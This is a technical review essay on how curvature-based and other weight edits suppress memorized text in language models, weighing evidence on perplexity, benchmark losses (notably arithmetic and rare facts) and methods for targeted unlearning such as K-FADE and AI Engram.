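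The two test sets also differ in suffix length, with 48 tokens in Dolma and 8 in the other. This exaggerates the contrast between BSN's 6% and its 60%, because scattered errors break long suffixes more often than short ones. An edit that made such errors at the same rate everywhere and left 60% of the 8-token suffixes intact would leave only 0.6⁶ ≈ 4.7% of the 48-token ones. BSN's sample outputs show that its errors are not spread so evenly, but the two percentages are still not directly comparable. Scoring only the first eight tokens of each Dolma suffix would put them on the same scale.

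Length can't explain the K-FAC result in the same way. A per-token error rate that left 16.1% of the 8-token suffixes intact would leave about 0.002% of the 48-token ones intact, but the actual figure was 3.4%. Either the edit caused more errors per token in the quotations than in the Dolma passages, or a few Dolma passages are unusually resistant to it. Some of the Dolma passages are lists of numbers, which a model may be able to continue without having memorized them.

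### What do the edited models write?

Perplexity reduces all damage to one number, so Merullo and colleagues also measured how much each edit changed the model's ranking of likely next tokens. They used a version of nDCG, a score that search engineers use to grade ranked lists. At each position in 200,000 tokens of ordinary text, they compared the edited model's ten most probable next tokens with the unedited model's top ten. The token at rank r in the edited model's list gets 11 − r points if it is also in the unedited model's list, and zero otherwise. Dividing each token's points by log₂(r + 1) gives more weight to the top ranks. The score at each position is the sum of these values divided by the highest possible sum, and the final score is the average over all positions.

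By this measure, BSN changed ordinary predictions much less than the other two methods. It scored 0.97, while the K-FAC edit and truncation both scored 0.91. For comparison, an edit that replaced only the ninth and tenth tokens at every position would score 0.97. Replacing the bottom three would give 0.94, and replacing the bottom four would give 0.89.

However, the published formula checks only whether a token was in the unedited model's top ten, not where it ranked there. An edit could swap the first and second choices at every position, which would change every word the model writes under greedy decoding, and still get a perfect score. The measure therefore shows how far the two sets of candidates overlap but doesn't capture their order, although the researchers intended it to.

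BSN has the better overlap but the worse perplexity, possibly because its damage is concentrated on a small share of tokens. Its rise in perplexity from 19.04 to 23.59 is an average increase in loss of 0.21 per token. An increase of about 10 on 2% of the tokens, with no change on the rest, would raise perplexity by about as much and barely affect the overlap. The K-FAC edit seems to change many predictions a little. A histogram of the increase in loss for each token would show whether this explanation is right.

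The sample outputs fit this explanation. The paper shows how the 7B models continued ten randomly chosen memorized prefixes. The BSN-edited model ended up repeating the word "measure" in seven cases, and in the other three the visible part of its output was identical to the unedited model's. BSN's average normalized distance on the Dolma passages also fits. It was 0.86, compared with 0.70 for the K-FAC edit and 0.75 for truncation, even though BSN left more strict matches than either. About a tenth of BSN's outputs were close matches, so the rest must have averaged more than 0.9, meaning they had almost nothing in common with the true text.

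The K-FAC-edited model usually wrote something different but plausible. For example, it wrote "the wedding hall was filled with guests" where the original passage, from a biblical parable, has "the wedding was furnished with guests". This might be a good outcome for a copyright holder, but it might not be for someone whose private information is in the passage, because a paraphrase can reveal the same facts.

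Models edited with BSN also produced nonsense after some ordinary prompts. Given "The opposite of up is", the 7B model answered "down" and then repeated "measure". This happened with three of the paper's eleven common prompts. The 1B model's nonsense was mostly counting (1, 2, 3 and so on). Such output is useless to a reader, and an attacker might also infer from it that the model had memorized the prompt's continuation.

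The K-FAC edit also had failures. The edited 7B model turned the witches' chant from *Macbeth* into an endless repetition of "toil and trouble". All three edited models could still recite the opening of the preamble to the US Constitution, which must appear many times in the training data. This is only one example, but it fits the prediction that very common passages are the hardest to separate from general ability.

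Perplexity and token overlap do not show which skills an edit has harmed. On some benchmarks, notably arithmetic, the K-FAC edit lowers scores much more than BSN does.

### Would random damage have worked as well?

Unlike Merullo and colleagues' study, *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) includes a random control. Its method reduces recitation by removing attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer, and it chooses heads that the model can do without on a language task. For comparison, the researchers removed heads at random and averaged the results over five runs. In one comparison on GPT-2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, random removal suppressed more memorized text than targeted removal, leaving 330 memorized sequences rather than 473.

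Random removal suppressed memorized text better, but it badly damaged the model. GPT-2-XL's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 61% to 20%.

BSN can stand in to some extent for a random edit that does as much damage as the K-FAC edit. It raised the 7B model's perplexity by 24%, compared with 20% for the K-FAC edit, and still left 60% of the quotations intact, so damage of that size evidently does not have to destroy short memorized passages. But if BSN's damage is concentrated on a few tokens, most quotations would escape it. An edit that slightly disturbs every prediction would break many quotations even if it had nothing to do with memorization. The K-FAC edit may be doing this, since its token overlap is lower than BSN's. A random control should therefore match the K-FAC edit in token overlap as well as in perplexity.

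### Images with wrong labels

The vision experiment gives better evidence that the K-FAC edit is selective. Merullo and colleagues edited a vision transformer trained with random labels on 10% of its images. Unlike a memorized passage, a mislabelled image has a correct answer that the network could have inferred. An edit that removed memorized labels but left general knowledge in place should therefore make the network give the true label, while one that only did damage would replace one wrong answer with another.

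| Edit | Mislabelled pictures: wrong label repeated | Mislabelled pictures: true label given | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Truncation | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| K-FAC edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

After either edit, the model gave almost none of the memorized wrong labels and classified most of the mislabeled pictures correctly. Random damage would be very unlikely to do that. Both edits changed the same layers and left the same share of wrong labels, but the K-FAC edit recovered the true labels of 7.6 percentage points more of the mislabeled pictures and had 3.9 points higher accuracy on new pictures. ImageNet's validation set contains 50,000 pictures, so the sampling error on the accuracy difference is about 0.3 points.

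Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers give the unedited network's accuracy on new pictures as 68.7%, not 67.0%. Measured from that figure, the K-FAC edit gained 3 points and truncation lost about 1. A network trained without any wrong labels reached 77.2%, so the K-FAC edit undid less than half of the harm from the wrong labels. The researchers also chose which layers to edit by how well the edits performed, and they don't describe a separate set of mislabelled pictures for the final test. The experiment doesn't include BSN.

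Bernstein and colleagues offer a mathematical account of how deleting weights can improve a network. They consider a linear model fitted to n examples, some of them with wrong labels. The inputs have r informative features and d features of pure noise. With limited data, the noise features happen to correlate with the wrong labels, so the model uses them to fit those labels. Deleting their weights after training lowers the expected squared error on new data by

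S · d / (n − r − d − 1),

where S is the variance that the wrong labels add. With 10,000 examples, 10 informative features and 1,000 noise features, the gain is about 11% of S. With no wrong labels, S is zero and there is nothing to gain.

This could explain why the K-FAC edit improved the vision model but made both language models worse at predicting ordinary text. The vision model had to store errors to fit the wrong labels on 10% of its training pictures, but a memorized quotation is not an error, so forgetting it corrects nothing. In the linear model, an informative feature that varies too little also becomes mixed up with the noise features, so deleting the noise removes useful knowledge.

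### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

Bernstein and colleagues' work on small networks comes closest to an independent replication, and it supports the idea behind the K-FAC edit. With 10% of labels wrong, as in Merullo and colleagues' vision experiment, keeping only the sharpest directions also led the networks to give some mislabelled images their true labels.

But the separation was less robust than the original results suggest. Bernstein and colleagues could see it only in individual layers, not when they ranked directions across the whole network using all the training images, including the mislabelled ones. They also measured how much each image contributed to the curvature of each direction in the first layer. Images of random noise contributed mainly to the flat directions, as expected, but mislabelled photographs accounted for about the same share of the curvature from the sharpest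 directions to the flattest. Memorizing a strange input may therefore affect the weights differently from memorizing a wrong answer to a normal input, and it is unclear which of the two a memorized passage of text resembles more.

Bernstein and colleagues ran controls with singular vectors and with random directions, but they present the results only as graphs, and their networks are far smaller than OLMo 2. None of their experiments involves reciting text.

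Another 2026 paper, *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues), does test recitation. It compared several weight edits on four models from three families, with a random-neuron control on one of them. It did not include the K-FAC edit or BSN, and each edit targeted a single known passage. Merullo and colleagues' own comparison covers only one family, whose two models share an architecture and much of their training data.

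No independent group appears to have published a rerun of the comparison between the K-FAC edit, truncation and BSN. The one public attempt to reproduce the K-FAC edit, *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, does not yet list its own results. The project's instructions estimate that collecting the statistics, finding memorized sequences and running the edits on a one-billion-parameter model would take about two hours on a modest graphics processor, so computing time is not the obstacle, at least for a small model.

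## What abilities does the edited model lose?

The 7B model predicted ordinary text about equally well after the K-FAC edit as after BSN, but the two methods harmed different skills. Merullo and colleagues tested both edited models on standard benchmarks. After the K-FAC edit, the model's scores were 95–106% of the unedited model's on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions that come with a source text. They fell to 74–86% on questions about facts it had to recall and 66–74% on mathematics.

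| Benchmark | What it tests | Unedited | K-FAC edit | BSN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School-level word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | Multiple-choice mathematics | 23.4% | 15.8% | 22.6% |
| PopQA | Facts from memory | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| TriviaQA | Facts from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| TriviaQA with article | The same kind of question, with a source | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
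| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.3% | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 75.1% | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Average of 27 varied tasks | 49.9% | 47.5% | 46.3% |

The K-FAC edit lowered the model's score by 22.8 percentage points on GSM8K and 20.9 on PopQA, while BSN lowered it by 6.5 and 2.8. On BIG-Bench Hard, BSN caused the larger drop, 3.6 points compared with 2.4 for the K-FAC edit. The study reports no benchmark scores for singular-value truncation, so it is unknown whether that edit damages the same skills.

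### Similar perplexity, different losses

Losses varied widely across the BIG-Bench Hard tasks. The K-FAC edit lowered object counting from 62.4% to 39.6% and multi-step arithmetic from 29.2% to 11.6%, and these two tasks account for about 60% of its net loss. The other 25 tasks lost an average of 1.0 point. BSN also harmed object counting, but it lowered multi-step arithmetic by 2 points. Its other large losses were in language and general knowledge. It lowered scores by 18.4 points on judging the order of adjectives and by 17.6 points on judging whether statements about sports are plausible, and it reduced word sorting from 13.6% to almost zero.

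Perplexity may barely rise when an edit damages a model's arithmetic, because few tokens in ordinary text depend on a calculation. Suppose one token in 200 is the result of a sum, and an edit raises the loss on each of those tokens by 2 nats. The correct results become about seven times less likely, but the average loss rises by only 0.01 and perplexity by about 1%.

A percentage of the original score can understate what a model has lost, because guessing still gets some multiple-choice questions right. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so a guesser would score about 10%. After the K-FAC edit, the model kept 67% of its original mathematics score but 43% of its margin over guessing. The 95–106% range for logical reasoning covers only a selection of tasks. On a BIG-Bench Hard task about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, the edited model kept 88% of its original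 score.

The results also do not show that the edit improves logic. The best result among the logic tasks is on Boolean expressions, where accuracy rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. The scores are all multiples of 0.4%, which implies 250 questions, so the edited model answered 12 more correctly. If the two scores came from separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.6 points, so chance could explain the gain.

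Merullo and colleagues illustrate the gain with the expression "False or not (True) and False", which the unedited model wrongly judged true and the edited model correctly judged false. The example does not show better reasoning, because both models wrongly evaluated "False or not (True)" as true. The unedited model then joined this result to the final "False" with "or", which gave true, while the edited model used "and", which gave false. Both models had split the expression in the wrong place, since "and" normally applies before "or", but in the edited model this second mistake cancelled the first.

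### The sheep problem

A problem from GSM8K shows more clearly what the model loses. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The unedited model calculates that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse has 160, then adds 20 + 80 + 160 = 260. The edited model writes the same words and gets both multiplications right, but gives the total as 220.

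Goodfire infers from this and similar examples that the lower mathematics scores come largely from calculation errors. This is plausible, because if a typical problem needs four calculations and the edit makes each one fail 10% of the time, a score of 67.5% falls to 67.5 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 44.3%, close to the 44.7% that the researchers measured. The edited model was less reliable than this assumes on SimpleMath, a set of bare two-digit additions and subtractions that the researchers generated, where it lost at least a quarter of its score. Word problems often use rounder numbers, which may make their calculations easier.

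Results on MMLU-Pro also suggest that the K-FAC edit mainly damages calculation. Scores fell most in mathematics, business, health, chemistry and physics, most of which involve calculation, and hardly changed in computer science and psychology. But not every solution from the edited model follows the original as closely as the sheep example does, and the researchers did not count how many wrong answers had a sound method. They could check by correcting the result of each calculation in the edited model's solutions and letting the model continue. If the GSM8K score returned to about 67%, the reasoning would be intact.

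### Which facts does the model forget?

Merullo and colleagues compared the edited model's losses across a dataset of 26 kinds of factual relation, such as a country and its capital. Accuracy changed by a few points at most for a country's largest city or a band's lead singer, but fell by 78% of its original value for the chief executives of companies. The relations they ranked as rarest generally lost the most accuracy.

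Scores fell further on PopQA, which includes many lesser-known people and works, than on TriviaQA. This fits the dilution argument, since a fact that matters to only a few documents closely resembles a memorized passage.

The ranking by frequency is only approximate. It comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data, and it reflects how regularly that model encoded each relation, which tends to increase with frequency. Chief executives also change more often than largest cities, so the training text may name several people for one company. That would make the model's answer less certain and easier for the edit to disrupt. Comparing well-known and obscure companies within this relation would separate this effect from that of frequency.

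The edited model retains some knowledge that it can use without a source. It kept 97% of its score on CommonsenseQA, and its psychology score on MMLU-Pro rose by a point. These tests cover more widely shared knowledge than TriviaQA and PopQA, but they also let the model choose from a list of answers, while TriviaQA and PopQA require it to produce a name. The edited model might still recognize some names it can no longer recall. A multiple-choice version of PopQA would show how many.

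### Why does arithmetic depend on flat directions?

Merullo and colleagues checked whether the damaged tasks use the flat directions that the edit deletes. They compared how strongly each task's inputs activate the sharpest 10% and the flattest 50% of directions in the edited layers. Memorized text activated the flat directions about 1.6 times as strongly as science questions with a supplied fact did, and the edited model kept almost its full score on those questions. SimpleMath inputs activated the flat directions relatively more than ordinary text did, and SimpleMath scores fell sharply. The paper plots this comparison for only four tasks, so it supports a link between using the flat directions and losing ability, but it doesn't show how well the activation ratios predict losses in general.

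One possible reason the edited model gets worse at arithmetic is that the original model had memorized the answers. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a model with seven billion weights could store all their sums. Goodfire compares this to people's reliance on memorized multiplication tables for mental arithmetic.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) conclude that four other models, including Llama 3 8B, do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorized table. About 200 neurons per layer in the middle and late MLPs, roughly 1.5%, were enough for the models to answer simple problems correctly. Most of these neurons implement a rule of thumb. One, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and makes the numbers in that range more likely. Many such rules together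 single out the right answer.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) describes something closer to a single mechanism in the more recent Llama 3.1 8B, where addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%. Setting the layer's other MLP neurons to zero, about 99.8% of the total, reduced it only to 86%. The model uses the same 28 neurons to work out which month comes six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and a later stage turns 14 into February.

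These neurons represent a number as positions on several circles, as Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains. The position on each circle is the remainder after dividing by a particular number. For example, 17 is at position 1 on the circle for 2, position 2 on the circle for 5 and position 7 on the circle for 10. The model adds on each circle separately, and the results together identify the sum. A mechanism like this is general because it works for sums the model has never seen, but it matters only when the text requires a calculation.

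That is enough to make it look flat on average, like a direction that serves a single memorized passage, so the K-FAC edit cannot distinguish the two. However, neurons differ from K-FAC directions, and Feucht and colleagues do not assume that their findings hold for other models. A direct test would be to find the addition neurons in OLMo 2 and measure how much of their weight the edit deletes.

The edit's location suggests it may not damage addition itself. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes how MLPs 14 to 18 build a representation of the sum and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into an output. The K-FAC edit changes layers 23 to 25 of 32. Llama 3.1 8B also has 32 layers and computes sums at layer 18. In the sheep example, the two OLMo models had written identical text up to the wrong total, so their computations before layer 23 were identical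 too. If OLMo 2 adds as early as Llama does, the edited model had already computed 260 and then failed to write it.

Llama sometimes fails in this way without any edit. When it named the wrong month, Feucht and colleagues could still recover the correct sum from its activations in 63% of their interventions. The same kind of test on the edited OLMo 2 model would show whether the edit harms the calculation or only the model's ability to output the result.

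Errors in the output stage could also arise simply because one wrong digit makes a sum wrong, while a sentence can still work with a slightly different word. *The Shape of Addition* attributes addition mistakes to noise in the model's activations, which can shift a continuous internal value enough to produce the wrong digit. If so, almost any edit that slightly disturbs many predictions would harm arithmetic more than reading or logic, regardless of which directions it removed. Zhang and colleagues found that several methods that delete neurons or weights without using curvature especially harmed the small TinyMem models trained on number sequences. BSN, which changed the ranking of likely tokens less than the K-FAC edit, also harmed arithmetic less.

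The remaining possibility is that the edit is too coarse, and deletes useful directions along with those that serve recitation. In the linear model of Bernstein and colleagues, where noise features have a variance of 1, a useful feature becomes mixed up with them when its own variance is below

1 + √( d / (n − r) ),

where n is the number of examples, d the number of noise features and r the number of useful ones. With 10,000 examples, 1,000 noise features and 10 useful ones, the threshold is about 1.32. A useful feature could therefore vary 30% more than the noise and still be lost with it. When few training labels are wrong, which is probably the more relevant case for language models, the linear model predicts best with nothing deleted.

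The explanation that the model memorized sums has the weakest evidence. Arithmetic may instead rely on rarely used parts of the model, which would give it low curvature, or it may be sensitive to noise, which might harm it even if its curvature were not low. Computing the K-FAC statistics on text with much more arithmetic could help decide between these two explanations. The directions needed for sums would then have higher average curvature, and the edit would keep them. If arithmetic recovered while recitation stayed low, the original edit was too coarse, and adding arithmetic to the sample would fix it. If recitation also returned, the two abilities would share directions. If arithmetic stayed poor, general disturbance from the edit would be the more likely cause.

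### Writing facts into flat directions

Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, use the same curvature ranking for the opposite purpose. They want to teach a model new facts without harming its abilities, so they confine the changes to the flat directions. They train the model on the new facts, but at each step they remove the part of the weight change that lies along the sharpest pairs:

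ΔW_projected = U_G ( (U_Gᵀ ΔW U_A) ⊙ M ) U_Aᵀ.

Here M is 1 for the flat pairs and 0 for the sharp ones, the reverse of the mask in the K-FAC edit. M also applies to the change ΔW, not to the existing weights.

After a curvature-based edit to teach it 3,000 facts from a standard dataset, Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the new answer 80.5% of the time in a question-and-answer format and 57.4% without it. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at 69.5%, and its GSM8K score rose from 73.5% to 76.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts lowered GSM8K to 50.0% and taught the model fewer of them. Computing the curvature statistics from only 100 text samples was enough to protect general ability.

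The two edits may affect arithmetic differently because CrispEdit adds to what the weights already hold in flat directions, while the K-FAC edit erases it. This could explain why storing 3,000 new facts in those directions does not cause similar losses, even if arithmetic depends on them. For example, if a flat pair has a coefficient of 2, training might change it by 0.1, whereas deletion changes it by 2. Predicted harm grows with the square of the change, so deletion would do 400 times as much. Each matrix also has tens of millions of pairs, and if arithmetic needs only a few of them, changes made for other reasons may largely miss them.

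The two results are consistent because flat directions can hold information that few texts need. A model can therefore learn new facts there with little effect on the average text. Much of what it already stores there is also rarely needed, so removing those directions removes rare facts, and apparently some of what the model uses for arithmetic, along with its ability to recite memorized text.

The comparison is imperfect, partly because CrispEdit changed the down projections of five layers, while the K-FAC edit changed the gate and up projections of three. The GSM8K scores in *CrispEdit* are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests a sample of about 200 problems and a standard error of around 3 points, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. More importantly, the general benchmarks don't test obscure facts like those the K-FAC edit damaged most, so new facts might overwrite such facts without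 lowering any reported score. Running a test such as PopQA before and after CrispEdit, leaving out the edited facts, would show whether this happens.

### Could a model reason without stored facts?

Some researchers hope to go further and deliberately remove most stored knowledge. Goodfire quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who suggested that AI agents might work better with less memory if they kept a "cognitive core". Bernstein and colleagues describe "intelligent yet ignorant" models that can reason but lack particular information. Such a model would look facts up, so the facts would be easier to correct or withdraw.

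The TriviaQA results give this idea some support. The K-FAC edit lowered the model's score by 13.2 points when it answered from memory, but by only 4.0 when it had the relevant article. So a model that can no longer recall a fact can still use a text that contains it. But the edited model is far from a cognitive core, because it still answers 59.8% of PopQA questions from memory, has lost some of its arithmetic ability, and has as many weights as before.

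Training a model to rely on outside facts from the start may separate factual knowledge from language ability more cleanly. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes models that learn to query a database as they generate text. The researchers first extract facts about people, places and other entities from the training text. During training, they exclude the database's answers from the loss, which gives the model little training signal to memorize them. The models' factual precision improved, and their language understanding did not suffer. A successor, *Co-LMLM* (2026), replaces the database with a searchable index of text passages and teaches the model when to search it.

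*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) instead removes cues about specific entities from the training text. The resulting models still scored well on language and reasoning tests. They were also better than ordinary models at using facts supplied in the prompt, by up to 7.8 points on a fact-checking benchmark. By contrast, the edited OLMo 2 model did slightly worse than the unedited model even when the prompt included the article.

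Arithmetic does not seem to need a large store of facts. *HRM-Text* (2026) reports that a small model did well on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of problems, after training on only 40 billion different tokens, only some of them from texts meant to teach facts. The K-FAC edit may therefore harm both factual recall and arithmetic because they are rarely needed in ordinary text, rather than because one depends on the other.

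Experiments that remove facts from a finished model are much more limited. In *Digital Metabolism*, Peng, Fang and Sun (2026) trained a model with half a billion weights to forget which countries 15 cities are in. The model no longer gave the answers from memory, but it answered correctly when the prompt supplied them. It also wrote out its steps more often on GSM8K, which they interpret as reasoning replacing recall. They call this evidence suggestive because the penalty they used to keep the model's language stable might also have made it wordier. Fifteen facts are also too few to show what happens when a model loses most of its knowledge.

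### Can lost skills be trained back?

Goodfire calls the K-FAC edit "heavy-handed" and suggests that one could apply it first and then train a few useful skills back in. There appears to be no published test of this, even in the 2026 studies that build on the edit. A simple test would be to train the edited model on arithmetic and measure GSM8K, PopQA and recitation at regular intervals.

Training the edited model on arithmetic could also bring back recitation, even if the new data contain none of the old passages. The edit deletes directions in only six matrices, so traces of a passage may remain elsewhere in the model, and training might enable the model to recite it again. Giving the unedited model the same arithmetic training would be a useful control, because it would show how much training alone changes recitation.

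The choice of weights to train could also matter. CrispEdit would put the recovered skill into flat directions, including those the K-FAC edit had just cleared. This should protect general ability, but it would also retrain the part of the weights most associated with recitation. Training a small, separate set of weights would leave the edited matrices unchanged, though the new weights could still learn to use traces of memorized text in the rest of the model. Researchers could also include known memorized prefixes in the training and penalize the original continuations. That would suppress only the passages they knew about and give up much of the K-FAC edit's advantage on unlisted text.

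Restoring some of the deleted coefficients would avoid training. Whoever made the edit still has the original weights, so they could compute K-FAC statistics on arithmetic alone, find the deleted pairs with the highest curvature there, and put those back. If addition in OLMo 2 depends on as few components as it does in Llama, a small number of pairs might be enough. Rare facts would be harder to recover because each may depend on different directions, and restoring all those directions could undo much of the edit.

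## Can an edit be aimed at one chosen passage?

The K-FAC edit cannot be aimed at one passage because no part of its calculation specifies one. It ranks pairs of directions by the curvature λᵢμⱼ, which Merullo and colleagues average over about 20 million tokens. A memorized sequence of 112 tokens would be less than 0.001% of that sample, so including it would hardly change the ranking. Requests to remove two different texts would therefore produce the same edited model. A developer can change the layers or the threshold, but neither setting specifies a particular text.

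An edit aimed at one passage must also take into account how much that passage depends on each part of the weights, compared with how much other text depends on the same part.

### Early methods

In 2020, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto proposed Fisher scrubbing for image classifiers. It adds random noise to each weight:

θᵢ′ = θᵢ + s · Fᵢ^(−1/4) · εᵢ.

Here s sets the strength, εᵢ is a random number, and Fᵢ is the weight's own entry in the Fisher matrix for the retained data. Weights that matter little for the retained data receive the most noise. The forget set affects the noise only by being absent from the retained data, so scrubbing disturbs anything rarely used, much as the K-FAC edit does.

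Selective synaptic dampening, by Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, adds a second Fisher value for each weight, computed on the forget set. It changes a weight only if Fᵢ(forget) is more than α times Fᵢ(all), and then multiplies the weight by κFᵢ(all)/Fᵢ(forget) or 1, whichever is smaller. For example, if α = 10 and κ = 1, a weight with a Fisher value of 0.5 on the forget set and 0.01 on all the data has a ratio of 50, so the method divides the weight by 50.

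One could use the same comparison to aim the K-FAC edit at one passage, by collecting a second set of statistics from that passage and deleting only the pairs with far more curvature there than on average. But well-memorized passages tend to have low Fisher curvature, so the comparison might miss the pairs the model uses to recite them.

A third approach estimates where training would have ended without the forget set. Up to scaling, it takes the step

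θ′ = θ + H⁻¹∇L(forget),

where H is the Hessian of the loss on the retained data. This is one step of Newton's method, and statisticians know the underlying estimate as an influence function. Suppose a model has a single weight θ and training minimizes half the sum of its squared distances from the numbers 1, 2 and 9. Training ends at their mean, 4. To forget the 9, take the slope of its loss at θ = 4, which is 4 − 9 = −5, and divide by the curvature from the other two numbers, which is 2. The step gives 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, exactly the mean of 1 and 2. With the curvature from all three numbers, the step would stop at 2.33.

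Warnecke and colleagues used this kind of step to remove number sequences they had planted in a small language model's training text. The step is exact only when the loss is quadratic, as in the example, and applying it to a large language model requires approximating H.

### Second-order steps on large language models

The least computationally demanding approximation keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which has one entry for each weight. *Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) uses it to make the largest changes to the weights that matter least to the retain set, and updates only a small set of added weights. *SUV* (2025), a method for removing copyrighted text, also starts from the Fisher matrix but uses the empirical Fisher to save memory. A diagonal ignores how weights interact, which was also Hassibi and Stork's objection to *Optimal Brain Damage*.

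K-FAC captures part of that interaction. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, use it in a method called K-FADE. They look for the change to the weights that raises the loss on the forget set fastest for a given change in the model's predictions on the retain set. Near the original weights, the change in predictions is about ½δᵀFδ, where δ is the change to the weights and F the Fisher matrix, which K-FAC approximates. The best direction is then F⁻¹∇L(forget). In the coordinates of the K-FAC edit, each coefficient changes by

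ΔCᵢⱼ = η · gᵢⱼ / (λᵢμⱼ + d),

where gᵢⱼ is the slope of the forget loss along the pair, η sets the step size, and d is a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero.

In the two-by-two example, the sharpest pair had a curvature of 12 and the flattest had 0.5. If the forget loss had the same slope along both and d were negligible, K-FADE would move the flat pair 24 times as far. Like the K-FAC edit, K-FADE works mainly in flat directions. But if the target does not use a flat pair, gᵢⱼ is zero and K-FADE leaves that pair unchanged.

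When testing K-FADE, McKinney and colleagues found that including the forget set in the curvature estimate generally made the edit less precise. Bernstein and colleagues saw a similar effect when they included mislabelled images. K-FADE can replace λᵢμⱼ with the measured average squared gradient along each pair. This would avoid some of the error K-FAC introduces by averaging inputs and gradients separately.

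The choice of forget loss also matters. Under the usual loss, the gradient with respect to a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The gradient at p = 0.99 is a fiftieth of the gradient at p = 0.5, so the most firmly memorized tokens hardly influence the direction of the step. For suppression, McKinney and colleagues instead use the logarithm of (1 − p)/p, whose gradient is the same size at any p. They found that it worked better, especially over many steps.

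Eight steps of K-FADE in layers 3 to 6 of Zephyr-7B, a chat model, lowered its accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 64.3% to 30.1% for hazardous biology and from 44.7% to 27.7% for cybersecurity. Guessing would give 25% on either subject. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 58.4% to 57.2%. Two earlier methods, RMU and ELM, suppressed the answers about equally well, but K-FADE changed the model's predictions on 30,000 ordinary instructions by about 45% less than RMU, the better of the two. The model edited with K-FADE still produced gibberish on some related prompts, particularly in cell biology, virology and genetics.

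McKinney and colleagues also tried their own version of SOUL, an earlier second-order method that uses a diagonal approximation. It reduced general knowledge more than the other methods at the same level of suppression. They mention this only as a preliminary result, so it is weak evidence that K-FAC's extra detail helps.

K-FADE targeted whole subjects rather than single passages, and each of its eight steps used 2,500 sequences. In a second benchmark, TOFU, the model had to forget facts about fictitious authors, and a single step improved on existing methods. Neither test measures whether a model recites a text from pretraining. Estimating the slope from a single passage would also be much noisier, and each new target requires another step, which may require refitting the curvature.

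### AI Engram

*AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses no gradients. The name comes from neuroscience, where an engram is the physical trace of a memory. For each weight matrix W, the method looks for a part W⁺ that should produce the same output as W on inputs from the target text and zero on inputs from reference text. Subtracting W⁺ would then reduce the matrix's output on the target to zero and leave its output on reference text unchanged.

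Both demands can rarely hold exactly, because target and reference text use many of the same directions. The natural compromise is to minimize the sum of the two squared errors. Let the columns of X⁺ be the target inputs and those of X⁻ the reference inputs, and let Σ⁺ = X⁺X⁺ᵀ and Σ⁻ = X⁻X⁻ᵀ record how strongly each set uses each direction. Setting the slope of the total error to zero gives W⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻) = WΣ⁺, and therefore

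W⁺ = WΣ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†.

The symbol † stands for the pseudoinverse, which inverts the matrix in the directions that some input uses and maps the rest to zero. The formula scales the response of W along each direction by the fraction of that direction's use that comes from the target. The edited matrix is W − αW⁺, where α sets the strength of the edit.

With one input and one output, the matrices are ordinary numbers. If w = 2, the squared target inputs add up to 9, and the squared reference inputs add up to 1, then w⁺ = 2 × 9/10 = 1.8, and the edit with α = 1 leaves a weight of 0.2. If the squared reference inputs add up to 81 instead, w⁺ = 2 × 9/90 = 0.2, and the edit leaves 1.8. The edit therefore removes more of the weight along a direction when the target accounts for a larger share of the squared inputs in that direction.

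The link to K-FAC comes from the matrix A, which is Σ⁺ + Σ⁻ divided by the number of inputs. If the loss were equally sensitive to every output direction, G would be a multiple of the identity matrix, and a pair's curvature would depend only on its input direction. The quantity to reduce is ‖WX⁺‖², the squared size of the matrix's output on the target. Its gradient is 2WΣ⁺, and dividing by this simplified curvature gives a multiple of W⁺. AI Engram therefore takes the same kind of step as K-FADE, but it reduces the matrix's output on the target instead of raising the forget loss, and it ignores how much each output direction affects the loss. Kwon and colleagues point out that only this interpretation, not the formula itself, requires uniform output curvature.

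The formula works poorly on single passages because Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are sums, not averages. Suppose a target of 112 tokens uses a direction with 100 times the average squared strength of the reference text, and the reference text has 20 million tokens. The target then contributes 11,200 (112 × 100) of a total of about 20 million, or 0.06%, so the edit would barely change that direction. A much smaller reference sample would strengthen the edit but protect less of the model. Kwon and colleagues did not face this problem in their language-model test, where the forget set was 10% of the data.

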